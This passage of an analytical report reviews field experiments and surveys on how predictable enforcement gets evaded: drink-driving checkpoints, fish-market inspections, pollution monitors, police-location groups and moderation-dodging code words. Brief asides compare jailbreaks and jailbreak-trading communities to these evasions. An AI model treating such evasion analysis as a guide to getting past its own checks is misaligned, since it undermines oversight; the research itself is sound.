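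Each driver starts with a guess about how likely a checkpoint is on each road during a crackdown. The more firmly he holds that guess, the less he revises it after driving the road. Suppose his guess for the second road is as firm as if he had driven it on eight nights and met one checkpoint. If he meets another on his next trip, his estimate rises from 1 in 8 (12.5%) to 2 in 9 (about 22%). If he had no firm view, a single checkpoint would push his estimate close to 100%.

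The estimates suggest that drivers held firm views only about the second road. They expected some police there, so once they knew a crackdown was under way, they avoided it, even in places that had never had a checkpoint. They expected few police on the third road but were unsure, so they tried it, met no police in the fixed areas and kept using it. This explanation fits the puzzling result of the final check, but many of the estimates behind it are very uncertain. For example, the estimate of how firmly drivers held their views about the second road is smaller than its margin of error.

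Accidents in the rotating areas stayed lower for the 90 days after the campaign, and J-PAL reports that the effect took about 91 days to disappear. During that time, deterrence depended entirely on drivers not knowing that the checkpoints had ended.

Banerjee and colleagues then used the model to work out when and where a station should hold 20 checkpoints over 120 days, given what drivers know. For drivers with the beliefs they estimated in Rajasthan, the best plan spreads the checkpoints over 100 days and puts 12 of the 20 on the second and third roads. In the model, this cuts drink driving by 67%, or by 72% if police announce the start of the campaign. If drivers know from long experience how long campaigns last and how often police check each road, a 20-day campaign with 18 checkpoints on the main road cuts it by 97%. These figures assume that police carry out every planned checkpoint.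 In the trial, police carried out only 63% of the planned checkpoints that surveyors visited, and allowing for missed checkpoints lowers the 67% reduction to 25%.

The simulated drivers who know the most are the easiest to deter. This is consistent with the trial because they know only the odds of a checkpoint on each road, not which road the police are on that night. Drivers on Lazear's announced stretch of road are in the same position.

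### Inspections of illegal fish sales in Chile

Drivers in Rajasthan could only avoid the police, but fish vendors in Chile also learned to pass inspections while breaking the law. Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, which sent inspectors to street markets during the 2015 ban. Vendors caught selling hake illegally lost the fish and faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

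The vendors work in groups that move together between markets on set days of the week. Of 106 groups, 83 received inspections. The researchers randomly assigned 39 of these to a predictable schedule, such as every Tuesday at 10 am, and 44 to visits on days that changed from week to week. They also randomly assigned 34 of the 83 groups to two visits a week and the other 49 to one.

Records of fines would have missed vendors who had learned to avoid being fined, so the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. The shoppers were mostly women between 40 and 50, like the markets' usual customers, and they asked for hake even when none was on display. They made about 900 visits in September. Hake became much harder to find in markets without inspections too, so the falls in the table are in addition to that general decline. The table also includes a campaign that urged consumers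 not to buy hake.

| Strategy | Further fall in the share of stalls selling hake (percentage points) | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable inspections | 19.2 | $4.51 |
| Predictable inspections | 6.0 | $13.11 |
| One inspection a week | 16.2 | $4.13 |
| Two inspections a week | 7.0 | $17.79 |
| Consumer campaign | 13 | $4.98 |

Predictable inspections had about a third of the effect of unpredictable ones, and that smaller effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant. Vendors on a predictable schedule seem to have kept selling hake wherever they didn't expect an inspector. The same vendor was more likely to sell hake at a market where inspectors had not visited her than at one where they had. That comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because Sernapesca chose which markets to visit within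 each group, partly for practical reasons.

The shoppers also saw how vendors got past inspectors. Some kept the hake out of sight, often in a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed it had been frozen since August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors were lenient about it. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell fish this way, and many vendors told the shoppers that it was really fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected markets were hiding it or passing it off as frozen.

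These tricks may explain why doubling the inspections seemed to make them less effective. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, a vendor learns from each visit that inspections are more common than she thought, but she also learns what inspectors overlook. She sells from hiding if her gain from selling is more than pF(1 − g) + c, where p is her estimate of the chance of an inspection, F is the fine, g is the chance that hiding works, and c is what hiding costs her in lost sales.

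Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gains $20 a day from selling hake and puts the chance of an inspection at 15%. Selling openly carries an expected fine of $30 a day, so she stops. Later she finds that hiding the fish works 60% of the time and costs $5 a day. Her expected fine falls to $12, for a total of $17 with the cost of hiding, and she starts selling again. If twice as many visits raised her estimate of the risk to 30%, the total would be $29 and she would not sell. But if the extra visits also taught her to hide fish successfully 80% of the time, the total would return to $17 and she would sell.

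The weekly data fit this story. Both frequencies had similar effects at the start of the month, but by the end the vendors who received more visits were selling more hake. VoxDev's *Catch and release* (2021) overstates the evidence by presenting the benefit of less frequent enforcement as a finding. A difference as large as the one between one and two visits a week would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time, and Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak did not specify their tests of the learning model in advance. In their simulation, the disadvantage of frequent visits lasts only from about the 12th period to the 24th, then reverses because there is a limit to how well vendors can hide fish. A regulator who inspected all year might still do better with more visits.

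The consumer campaign avoided the problem of evasion. Sernapesca sent letters to about 20,000 addresses, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people to respect the ban. The campaign's estimated effect was about the same as that of inspections overall, and was also uncertain. Vendors who faced only the campaign did no hiding or "freezing". They had no inspector to fool, and hiding the fish would not have brought back customers who no longer wanted it. The government expanded the campaign the following year.

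### Air-pollution monitors that run every sixth day

Drivers in Rajasthan and vendors in Chile had to work out the pattern of checks for themselves, but some of the monitors that regulators use to enforce the US Clean Air Act follow a public schedule. These monitors take a reading only once every six days. A polluter who knows one date can calculate all the others, so coverage is complete in the terms used for police checks.

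In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to measure air quality over these monitors on the days when they were off. The dates weren't randomised, but the comparison is close to an experiment. Because the monitoring schedule repeats every six days, monitored days fall equally often on each day of the week over time. The weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle either. So if the air is regularly cleaner on monitored days, people are probably reacting to the monitor.

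Zou found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. He attributes the gap to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially in high-pollution periods when a city is most at risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing and mining.

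This resembles Lazear's driver, who knows where the police are and slows down only there. The public schedule also biases the measurements. Suppose a factory cuts its emissions by 30% on the one day in six that is monitored and makes no cuts on the other five. The monitors would record a 30% reduction, but the factory's annual emissions would fall by only 5%.

### Whether offenders told each other

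These researchers measured how much predictability weakens a check, however offenders came to predict it. None of them randomly gave some offenders information about the checks and withheld it from others. The polluters Zou studied all had access to the same schedule, so he could compare days but couldn't compare informed polluters with uninformed ones. Banerjee and colleagues considered announcing the Rajasthan campaign in randomly selected areas, but decided against it because they couldn't be sure of informing all drivers in the time available.

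Banerjee and colleagues looked for signs that drivers were telling each other about checkpoints. If drivers learn about a checkpoint only by meeting it while drunk, few learn anything on a given night, and most of those wouldn't have driven drunk the next night anyway, so accidents should fall gradually. If drivers tell each other, many more will know by the next day, and accidents should drop at once. The researchers found no significant drop in the three days after a checkpoint. The test is weak because an average police station had only about one night-time accident a month. The data come from a mostly rural area in 2010 and 2011.

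If drivers there did learn alone, fixed checkpoints lost much of their effect within weeks without any sharing, and a group chat could only have sped this up. With rotating checkpoints, a driver can't work out from experience which of three roads the police have picked at random tonight, but he can read it in a post. Police location communities could therefore do the most damage to rotating checkpoints, which worked best in the trial because drivers didn't know where the police would be. The trial gives a rough idea of how much protection is at stake, but no estimate of how much of it such a community would destroy.

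In Chile, there are some signs that news of the inspections spread between markets. About 4% of vendors in uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one hid or "froze" their hake, compared with none in markets further away. But uninspected markets where a vendor knew someone in an inspected group also seemed to sell about 7 percentage points less hake, though this could be chance. Vendors who talk about inspections may pass on a warning as well as ways to evade them.

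### Randomising checks as a remedy

Making a check unpredictable can take few extra resources. In Chile, it raised the cost of inspections by 10%, because inspectors had to be on call for longer, but roughly tripled the inspections' effect. In Rajasthan, rotation meant spending many nights at the police chiefs' second or third choice of location, yet officers caught at least as many drunk drivers per night as they did at the chiefs' first choice. Choosing the dates of pollution readings at random would require no extra readings, though staff would have to be available on more days.

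Randomising works less well when there are too few inspectors. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak show that in the long run a very small force does better by concentrating on one market, because spreading it over two leaves the risk of being caught too low to deter anyone in either. Lazear reaches a similar conclusion about roads with few police.

Changing the time or place of a check also doesn't help against people who know how to pass it. A Chilean vendor who keeps hake in a cooler is fairly safe whatever day the inspector comes. Sernapesca would have had to change the inspection itself, by having inspectors search coolers and fine people for "frozen" hake, and vendors might then have found another way to pass. A jailbreak is more like keeping hake in a cooler than avoiding a checkpoint, because it is a way to pass a check.

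Random dates also help little if the people being inspected control the equipment. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for air-pollution monitors that local operators seemed to shut down strategically. They tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters of suspicious ones in 14 metropolitan areas. The remedies they assess include remote sensing, which would let regulators measure the air without relying on the local monitor.

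## Surveys and observation of drivers who share police locations

The field experiments show little about how often offenders learn about checks from each other. Researchers at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, Australia, have studied this by asking drivers. Most of their studies concern roadside drug testing and Facebook communities that share police locations.

### Who reads the posts

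*Police location pages and groups on Facebook* (Mills, Truelove and colleagues, 2022) used an online questionnaire to survey 890 Queensland motorists, recruited through Facebook, who had taken cannabis, MDMA or methamphetamine in the previous year. A quarter (219) used police location communities, and 94 of these users (43%) did so to avoid drug tests. The researchers' summary for The Conversation lists other reasons, including traffic updates, speed cameras and avoiding breath tests, so some of the other 125 users were also trying to avoid the police.

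Users and non-users thought it similarly unlikely that police would catch them if they drove after taking drugs. Mills and colleagues also found no difference in drug driving between the two groups. However, 142 users (65%) had driven after taking drugs at least once in the past year, compared with 379 of the 671 non-users (56%). A gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so the finding of no difference probably refers to how often people drove after taking drugs, not whether they did so at all.

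Much larger differences appeared when the researchers divided the users by motive.

| | Used posts to avoid drug tests (94 people) | Used posts only for other reasons (125 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average drug-driving trips in the past year | 75 | 31 |
| Score for disordered drug use (out of 44) | 16.93 | 11.82 |
| How often they viewed posts | A few times a week | A few times a month |
| Rating of the posts' accuracy (out of 10) | 6.57 | 5.20 |
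| Expectation of drug driving again | "Unlikely" to "likely" | "Very unlikely" to "unlikely" |

The survey can't show that the posts caused any of these differences. Someone who drives on drugs every week has more reason to look up police locations, and the avoiders' heavier drug use suggests that many would have driven on drugs often anyway. The respondents also had to remember their offences and be willing to admit them. The researchers found everyone through Facebook, so the survey is a poor guide to how many drug-taking motorists use such pages.

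Users as a whole offended about as often as non-users, although the avoiders offended much more than other users. The figures in the table imply that users averaged about 50 drug-driving trips a year. If non-users also averaged 50, the 125 people who read the posts for other reasons drove on drugs less often than people who didn't read them. One would expect this pattern if the posts changed nobody's driving and frequent offenders had more reason to use them to avoid tests. But it could also appear if the posts encouraged the avoiders to offend while reminding other users that police were about. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

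Most of these respondents also had little fear of being caught by a drug test, whether or not they read the posts, so the posts may have had little deterrence to weaken, as on Lazear's road with few police.

### How much of the offending the avoiders account for

The avoiders made up 11% of the sample. They reported an average of 75 drug-driving trips each in the year, or about 7,050 altogether, nearly two-thirds of the total for all users. Their share of the whole sample's trips depends on how often non-users drove on drugs. It is about 16% if non-users averaged 50 trips, and about 22% if they averaged 31, as the other users did.

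Drivers who use the posts to avoid police account for a sixth to a fifth of the offending, which is enough to matter to the police. That share includes trips they would have made without the posts. If the posts revealed half of the testing sites in time, and these drivers avoided every one revealed, police would miss half of the avoiders they would otherwise have stopped. Assuming that every trip carries the same risk of meeting police, that is between 8% and 11% of all the drug drivers in the sample whom police would otherwise have met. This loss is modest, but the drivers missed would be frequent offenders, whom police presumably most want to catch.

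The loss of deterrence is harder to estimate because it consists of trips that the avoiders would not have made without the posts. It is probably well below 16% of the total, since people who never looked at the posts also drove on drugs often and expected to get away with it. A few people who drive on drugs every day could also account for much of the gap between the averages of 75 and 31, since each adds 365 trips.

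### What readers do after a warning

In *Facebook and drug driving*, Mills, Truelove and Freeman (2023) examined what members of these communities wrote in two groups and three pages. They found 282 posts about drug-testing operations from February to April 2021, about three a day, with 1,823 comments. Some commenters described driving on drugs without being punished, and some had changed their driving after seeing an operation. Others complained that the tests were meant to raise revenue, or didn't know how long to wait after taking a drug before driving.

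The commenters were writing for each other rather than answering a researcher's questions, so their comments are useful evidence of what readers learn from the posts. A reader who opens a post for a location may also find stories of people who got away with it, which Stafford and Warr would count as vicarious experience of avoiding punishment. But people who comment may differ from those who only read. The number of posts also doesn't show what share of police operations they covered, since calculating that would require a police record of the operations running at the time.

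Mills and Truelove (2024), in *Is drug driving more common among those who know where the police are*, directly asked 640 people how they reacted to posts in the communities. All had taken cannabis, methamphetamine, MDMA or cocaine in the past 30 days, and nearly three-quarters were men. About a third (215) used the communities for information about drug tests. Respondents reported 946 decisions to take a back road and 473 to delay driving after seeing such posts.

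This is the most direct evidence that the posts help people avoid detection. Two-thirds of the reported reactions were detours, which leave a drug driver on the road with less risk of meeting the police. Delaying the trip may be safer if the drug wears off, but it may only mean waiting for the police to leave. The totals average more than four detours per person who used the posts for this purpose, though a few frequent drivers could have made most of them. The totals also depend on people's memory of what they did and why.

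People who used the posts to avoid drug tests worried more about being caught than people who didn't use the communities, and they knew more about the penalties. This need not conflict with the 2022 survey, where users and non-users saw the risk similarly, because that comparison included everyone who came for traffic news. A driver can also think a drug test unlikely and still worry about it because he would lose his job without a licence. Such worry is a reason to look at the posts, so the posts may not have caused it. The share of people using posts to avoid drug tests was higher than in the 2022 survey, but this doesn't show that the practice grew, since everyone in the second sample had taken drugs within the past month.

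Mills, Freeman and Truelove (2024), in *Finding the Police Before the Police Find Them*, interviewed 30 Queensland motorists who used police-location communities and took illegal drugs, medical cannabis or both. The interviews support the idea that worry comes first. Participants thought the drug-driving laws were unfair and feared what a charge would do to their lives, and they described delaying trips and driving around the tests. They were volunteers who already used the communities, so although they could explain their own motives well, the study can't show how common those motives are.

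Knowledge about the tests themselves seems to spread less well than knowledge of their locations. Queensland added cocaine to its roadside tests in 2023. *Understanding roadside drug testing (RDT) in a digital age* (Anderson, Schoots and Truelove, 2026) surveyed 796 Queensland drivers, recruiting mainly people with a history of illegal drug use. While 95% knew that police carried out the tests, fewer than half knew that the tests covered cocaine, and only about a quarter could correctly identify all the drugs tested for.

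Among the drug users in that survey, the best predictors of drug driving were a low expectation of being caught and experience of getting away with it. Drivers gain more of that experience each time they successfully detour around police, so posts sharing police locations could gradually encourage more offending even if they have little effect on any one night. Cause and effect are hard to separate, though, as in earlier studies of punishment avoidance.

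### Alerts from navigation apps

Facebook communities mostly help people who go looking for police locations, but navigation apps such as Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze can also show enforcement locations to drivers who only wanted directions. Truelove, Nicolls and colleagues (2023), in *Road rule enforcement and where to find it*, searched two app stores in 2021 and 2022 and found 73 apps that drivers could use to avoid enforcement. All of them showed speed cameras, but only 13 marked police on a map, and few mentioned breath or drug tests. Many also had features that help drivers obey the law, such as displaying the speed limit (54 apps) or warning drivers who exceeded it (30 apps). By November 2024, Truelove, Nicolls and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2024), in *I'm coming home from a party*, had noted that the mainstream apps can also warn drivers about random breath tests.

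Truelove, Nicolls and colleagues also surveyed 468 Australian drivers, about half of whom had an app that showed enforcement locations. Drivers with an app were more willing to exceed the speed limit by 10 km/h in the following month, but no more willing to use a hand-held phone. This could be because the apps showed many speed cameras and hardly any phone cameras, or because people who like to speed were more likely to install such an app. The survey measured what drivers said they were willing to do, not how fast they drove.

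A second study, *Police and public perspectives on the use and impacts of technology* (Truelove, Stefanidis and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 622 drivers in Queensland, where using a hand-held phone while driving is illegal. A third of them were students recruited through the university. Of the 508 who used navigation apps or similar technology, only nine had ever changed their route to avoid being caught using a phone. Drivers can put a phone down until they have passed the camera, just as they can slow down for a speed check. This may be why detours were so much more common in the drug-driving survey, although the two surveys asked different questions.

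Truelove, Stefanidis and colleagues also found that drivers who checked Facebook police pages before setting off had 2.6 times the odds of being frequent phone offenders. Time on the road may explain much of this link. Drivers who checked the pages spent nearly 17 hours a week driving, compared with 11 for those who didn't, and frequent phone offenders also drove for longer than the others. The analysis did not separately adjust for hours of driving, so it can't separate the effect of the pages from the effect of driving more.

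Focus groups suggest that the same alert affects drivers in different ways. *I probably feel slightly more invincible* reports discussions with 58 Queensland drivers who used technology that warned them of enforcement. Most used it mainly for navigation. The warnings encouraged some drivers to obey the rules, while others used the warnings to avoid being caught. Truelove, Stefanidis and colleagues interviewed police officers, several of whom expected both effects, with drivers behaving near the camera and picking up their phones again after passing it. None of these studies tracked cars, so the claim that drivers offend more where they expect no check depends on what people say.

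### Braking before the camera

Speed measurements show drivers slowing down only near cameras, a pattern researchers call the "kangaroo effect". *Discovering Speed Changes of Vehicles from Audio Data* (Kubera, Wieczorkowska and colleagues, 2019) describes an observation of more than 6,000 drivers at 50 speed cameras across Poland. About a kilometre before the camera, drivers were doing 90 to 95 km/h. They braked hard around 450 metres away, kept to a 50 km/h limit for only about 100 metres on either side of the camera, and then accelerated sharply. At one site with a limit of 70 km/h, the average speed past the camera was 36 km/h, low enough to disrupt traffic.

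Kubera and colleagues say that drivers often behave like this because an app has warned them. They didn't collect the figures themselves and apparently took them from a 2010 article on a Polish motoring website. Drivers can also see a fixed camera or remember it from the day before, so the observation shows how they respond to a check whose position they know, but not how often they learned it from an app.

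Nor does the braking mean that cameras are useless. Kubera and colleagues also cite research which found that cameras reduce crashes by about 20%, with a smaller effect further away. To relate speed to deaths they use the Power Model, which the Swedish researcher G. Nilsson developed in the 1980s. For fatal crashes, it says:

F₂ / F₁ = (v₂ / v₁)⁴

Here v₁ and v₂ are the average speeds before and after a change, and F₁ and F₂ are the corresponding numbers of fatal crashes. A 1% rise in average speed therefore produces about 4% more fatal crashes.

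The model gives a rough idea of when slowing down near a camera makes the whole road safer. On a ten-kilometre road where fatal crashes are equally likely on every kilometre, an alert that makes drivers 10% slower on the kilometre with the camera would reduce the road's fatal crashes by about 3.4%. If drivers then made up time by going just 1% faster on the other nine kilometres, the gain would disappear. But if half of the road's fatal crashes happened on the kilometre with the camera, the same alert would prevent about 17% of them, and drivers would have to go nearly 8% faster elsewhere to cancel the benefit. These numbers are illustrative, and Nilsson's model describes average speeds on a road better than sudden braking.

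### Arguments for and against open warnings

The case for open warnings is therefore strongest when police put a speed camera at an especially dangerous place. The camera is there to slow traffic, and a driver who slows down because an app warned him is as safe as one who slows down because he saw the camera.

Truelove, Stefanidis and colleagues interviewed 15 police officers in Queensland, from a list that senior police supplied, and several welcomed the alerts because they reminded drivers that enforcement was going on. One said a camera might operate for three hours, but drivers who saw the alert late would still be slowing down after the officers had left. Another thought out-of-date posts made the police seem more numerous than they were. Other officers thought the alerts made little difference to their work, or encouraged drivers to offend elsewhere. In the United States, NHTSA, the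 federal road safety agency, suggests that police might be able to use app alerts to deter speeding more widely, but notes that the National Sheriffs' Association worries about drivers using them to avoid enforcement.

Drivers who see more enforcement may expect more of it. *Do they need to be tested* found that people who had seen roadside drug testing at least twice thought they were more likely to be caught than people who had seen it once or never. The difference was small, and driving past officers at work may make a stronger impression than reading a post about them.

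The case against warnings is strongest for drink and drug driving, because the Queensland survey suggests that drivers are more likely to take a back road than to wait. Exact warnings do more harm than vague ones, which is why the Belgian police usually hid the radar on the stretches they announced. Phones also distract drivers. In the Queensland phone survey, a third of the technology users used other phone functions while driving with the technology, mostly to play music, although many would presumably have done that without police alerts.

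Crash records would test these arguments better than surveys. Truelove, Stefanidis and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no previous research had provided data on whether such alerts made roads safer or more dangerous. The later Queensland studies, including the one from 2026, rely on drivers' accounts of their own behaviour, so they don't settle the question. Researchers might get convincing evidence by comparing speeds and crashes on similar roads before and after an app started showing enforcement locations, or by getting an app company to switch off the alerts for randomly chosen users.

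### Smaller checkpoints, more signs and legal bans

Police in Canterbury, New Zealand, responded to the posts by changing their checkpoints. The Otago Daily Times' *Thwarting social media aim of new police drink driving tactic* reports that they began trialling "micro checkpoints", in which one or two patrol cars stop drivers in areas with a high risk of drink driving. Inspector Greg Cottam said a key reason was that Facebook groups were telling motorists where to find the large "booze buses" police usually use. Officers now have hand-held devices whose readings can be used as evidence, so they no longer need the equipment on the bus. The small checkpoints are much quicker to set up and need far fewer officers.

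Splitting a large operation into small ones makes each post less useful to drivers. If police replace one bus with four patrol cars in different places, a single report reveals a quarter of the checks instead of all. Drivers whose compliance depends on uncertainty might then ignore the report, as those below the coverage threshold do in the extension of Lazear's model. But small checkpoints are less conspicuous, so fewer drivers see them and sense that police are around. Canterbury police still run large checkpoints.

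Cottam said the tactic was working. In the first week of a campaign against drink driving, police tested 3,474 drivers at checkpoints in Canterbury and found 19 over the limit. Those figures don't separate the small checkpoints from the large ones, so they can't show whether the small ones caught drivers who would have avoided a large one. Police could test this fairly easily by recording the share of drivers over the limit at each kind of checkpoint, on the same nights and in similar areas, before and after someone posted its location.

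The Queensland researchers want enforcement to be more visible. In The Conversation they suggest more signs at drug-testing operations, since many motorists don't realise that police often test for drugs and alcohol at the same stop. Truelove, Nicolls and colleagues also propose putting signs where no check is running, to warn drivers that they could be caught. These would have the same effect as an out-of-date post, but drivers might learn to ignore them if they rarely met any police.

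Truelove, Nicolls and colleagues wrote in 2023 that France, Germany and Switzerland had banned the use of apps that reveal police enforcement. They relied on online articles rather than the legislation, so this is only a rough guide to what each country prohibits. These bans apply to the driver who receives a warning, whereas the woman in Ibiza faced a fine for sending one. Either kind of rule can be hard to enforce, because police can't easily tell whether a driver has an app open for directions or for its alerts, and someone who posts in a closed group may be hard to find.

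Governments also publish some of this information. Officers in Queensland said that the locations of fixed cameras are on government websites, and a government department developed one of the apps in the 2023 review. That app could tell drivers where mobile speed cameras were. A ban on sharing would therefore need to distinguish the checks that authorities want drivers to know about from those that work only as a surprise.

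A ban might also do little to change drivers' minds. The drivers whom Mills and colleagues interviewed already considered the drug-driving laws unfair, and Anderson and colleagues found that people who saw the police as less legitimate used technology more to avoid enforcement. If a ban lowered drivers' opinion of the police further, some might move to private groups, where officers would find it harder to see which checkpoints members had reported.

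## Studies of online communities that share ways around moderation

Members of a moderated online community have to find each other without the moderators finding them, as drivers do when they share police locations in closed groups. They mostly do this by agreeing on a new spelling or code word when a platform blocks a term, and every member then has to learn it.

### How word filters work and what respelling costs

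A simple word filter compares the words in a post or search with a list of banned terms. If a word matches a term exactly, the platform hides the post, returns no results or shows a warning. Changing one letter prevents a match. The platform can add the new spelling to its list, or program the filter to undo common substitutions before comparing words. But broader rules also catch more harmless words, and people can keep inventing spellings. If every letter of an eight-letter word had two recognisable substitutes, there would be 3⁸, or 6,561, ways to write it.

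Most of those spellings would be useless to a community. A tag groups posts only if people spell it the same way, so members have to settle on a few versions and tell newcomers about them. A moderator who learns these versions can block them.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, give a formula for the trade-off between being understood and avoiding detection. *Algospeak* is wording that people change so that human readers understand it but automated moderation doesn't. If a writer alters a message by an amount d, U(d) is the share of readers who still understand it and D(d) is the chance that the filter catches it. The writer wants to make U(d) × (1 − D(d)) as large as possible, but altering the message more lowers both U and D. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the formula.

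| Wording | Readers who understand it | Chance the filter catches it | Average share of readers reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| Lightly respelled | 95% | 80% | 19% |
| Heavily respelled | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| Code word that few people know | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| The same code word after someone posts a glossary | 90% | 5% | 85.5% |
| The same code word after moderators read the glossary | 90% | 90% | 9% |

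Publishing the glossary makes the code word far more useful until the moderators act on it, after which the writer reaches about as many people as before. The harm therefore depends mostly on how long the moderators take to find the glossary. Communities that trade jailbreaks face the same choice between reaching more people and staying unnoticed.

Moderators sometimes learn of a new spelling from people outside the community. In *People are using coded language to avoid social media moderation*, the journalist Steinberg (2021) describes asking Twitter about a respelling of a word related to COVID-19, which presumably many users relied on. Twitter replied that it was working to add that spelling to its detection systems.

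### Instagram's limits on eating-disorder tags

In 2012, after press criticism, Instagram began to block searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and to put warnings on others. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor et al., 2016) studied what the communities did next by looking for variant spellings of the moderated tags in 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014.

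Members had adopted many such variants, which became more elaborate over time. Participation and support were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used them. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), posts with the variants also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community did.

The claim in the full headline of the university's release that banning words "makes it worse" is stronger than these comparisons can support. The people who learn a new spelling are probably the most committed members, and perhaps the most unwell. Suppose a tag has 1,000 posts. Casual members wrote 800 of them, which get 5 likes each, and committed members wrote 200, which get 10 each, so the average is 6. After a ban, all 200 of the committed members' posts move to a new spelling, but only 200 of the casual members' posts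 do. The average under the new spelling is 7.5 likes, 25% higher, although nobody has become more active and the total number of likes has halved. The same selection could make the posts under the new spelling look more severe.

The ban may also have made some people worse by cutting them off from members who were less ill or were trying to recover. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after the ban and compare them with similar people whose tags Instagram left alone. The study does show that the ban failed to break up the communities, and that respelling let their most active members keep meeting.

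*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compares discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok. Users expressed worries and looked for support in similar ways on all three, but weaker moderation, as on Twitter/X, allowed closed circles to form that amplified the promotion of anorexia. This is a reason not to conclude that platforms should moderate less, but the three platforms differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of moderation.

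Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to organisations that offer help when someone selects a tag, or having the search box suggest terms related to recovery. Because nothing is blocked, members have less reason to invent new spellings, and people who need help stay where the platform can offer it. Similarly, the Chilean campaign that asked consumers not to buy hake did not rely on inspections that vendors could evade. But leaving the tags searchable would also make the harmful posts easier for curious newcomers to reach, and Chancellor's suggestions were untested.

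### Communities that do without tags

Members can also find each other without respelled tags. Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, looked for posts that a study of tags would miss. On Instagram, she searched account names and profiles and found 96 accounts related to eating disorders, of which 74 were public. On Tumblr, she followed topics and collected posts from 50 accounts that the site then recommended. Only 779 of the 2,612 posts she examined, or 30%, had any tag.

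Members recognised each other by profile details and image styles that are hard to interpret without experience. Gerrard needed a long time to learn these signals, while paid moderators have only a few seconds for each post. Some of the signals also appear on ordinary fitness accounts, so a filter that looked for them would produce many false positives. Many members stated in their profiles that the account didn't promote anything, which Gerrard reads as partly a message to moderators.

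Gerrard suggests that members avoided tags because they knew platforms were watching them, but her figures cast some doubt on this. Instagram blocked the results of some tag searches, while Tumblr only showed a warning that users could scroll past. If blocking drove people away from tags, one would expect fewer tagged posts on Instagram, but 35% of the posts she collected there had tags, compared with 22% on Tumblr. This comparison isn't decisive, because the two sites have different customs and she chose the accounts in different ways. However, she also had no posts from before 2012 that could show a change in tagging.

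She also found that people often didn't need to evade anything. She posted nothing and didn't follow or like any user, but the platforms began recommending more of this material after she browsed and saved some of it. Pinterest emailed her these recommendations almost daily. If a platform already recommends the content, a shared code word helps members find little that they wouldn't have found anyway.

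Gerrard calls tag moderation rather ineffective, but she also thinks it may be meant to protect newcomers rather than people already in these communities. It may have done that better than she implies, since Instagram mostly kept people from reaching the content through tags. Someone who searches for a well-known term out of curiosity and finds nothing may give up, because they don't know the code words established members use. The filter can therefore keep much of its protective value for newcomers even after it loses nearly all its effect on members. Neither study measured how many curious people gave up.

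Researchers who describe such codes risk becoming a source of evasion information themselves. Gerrard discusses this risk and argues that these communities support their members as well as harm them, that members already face stigma, and that researchers need a sound justification for exposing their secrets. She therefore avoided usernames and substantial quotations.

### What vaccine-opposed users believe about moderation

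Users who want to evade moderation usually don't know how it works. In *Folk Theories of Avoiding Content Moderation*, Moran, Grasso and Koltai (2022) analysed posts and temporary "stories" by vaccine-opposed Instagram users, who disguised words related to vaccines and used Instagram's features creatively. Moran and colleagues call this "folk theorization", in which people without inside knowledge develop their own ideas about what makes a post visible.

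Such theories can be wrong. Media Matters, a media-monitoring advocacy group, found dozens of users attaching a pro-vaccination Instagram feature to anti-vaccine or unrelated posts because they believed it protected them from moderation. Independent researchers couldn't confirm that it had any effect. One user in Steinberg's article misspelled a word and said they were testing whether Instagram's information label would still appear. The label hadn't appeared eight days later, but Instagram might not have labelled the post with the correct spelling either. A proper test would need many pairs of posts that differed only in the spelling.

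False theories about evading moderation spread easily because most posts escape it anyway. If a platform catches 10% of posts on some subject and a trick does nothing, 90% of the people who try it will still see it "work". They may recommend it in good faith, while those whose posts disappear can blame themselves for applying it wrong. A collection of shared tricks can therefore look impressive but do very little to help people evade moderation. A successful jailbreak is easier to verify, because the user can see the answer.

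Facebook users also look on other platforms for advice on getting around its rules. *'Just a little hack'* (Gillett, Gray and Valdovinos Kaye, 2024) studies YouTube videos and Reddit threads in which users discuss how to do this. Facebook can't delete these discussions, but its staff can read them as easily as anyone else.

Sharing beliefs about moderation can also make people obey the rules. Kiowa County Press' *A researcher asked COVID anti-vaxxers how they avoid Facebook moderation* describes groups that set their own rules for posting. One member told the researcher that they now checked other people's posts and deleted those that were obviously untrue or controversial. The group did this to avoid Facebook's attention, but it also reduced the amount of content that Facebook wanted to remove.

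Punishment works less well on people who gain status from it. Moran told Steinberg that users who opposed vaccines treated losing an account almost as a "badge of honor", and that their followers quickly moved to the replacement account. Certainty of punishment deters most offenders, but here it could have made some accounts more influential.

Moran thought code words strengthened the bond between people who understood them, and perhaps their trust in the message, but confused outsiders and so might reduce the movement's reach. This is plausible but unmeasured. Facebook told Steinberg that coded language is to be expected when a platform enforces its rules. That is reasonable, but people would also use code words if enforcement were merely annoying. Facebook also said it had removed 20 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation and labelled over 190 million pieces of COVID-19 content. Nobody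 can calculate a detection rate from those figures without an estimate of how much Facebook missed.

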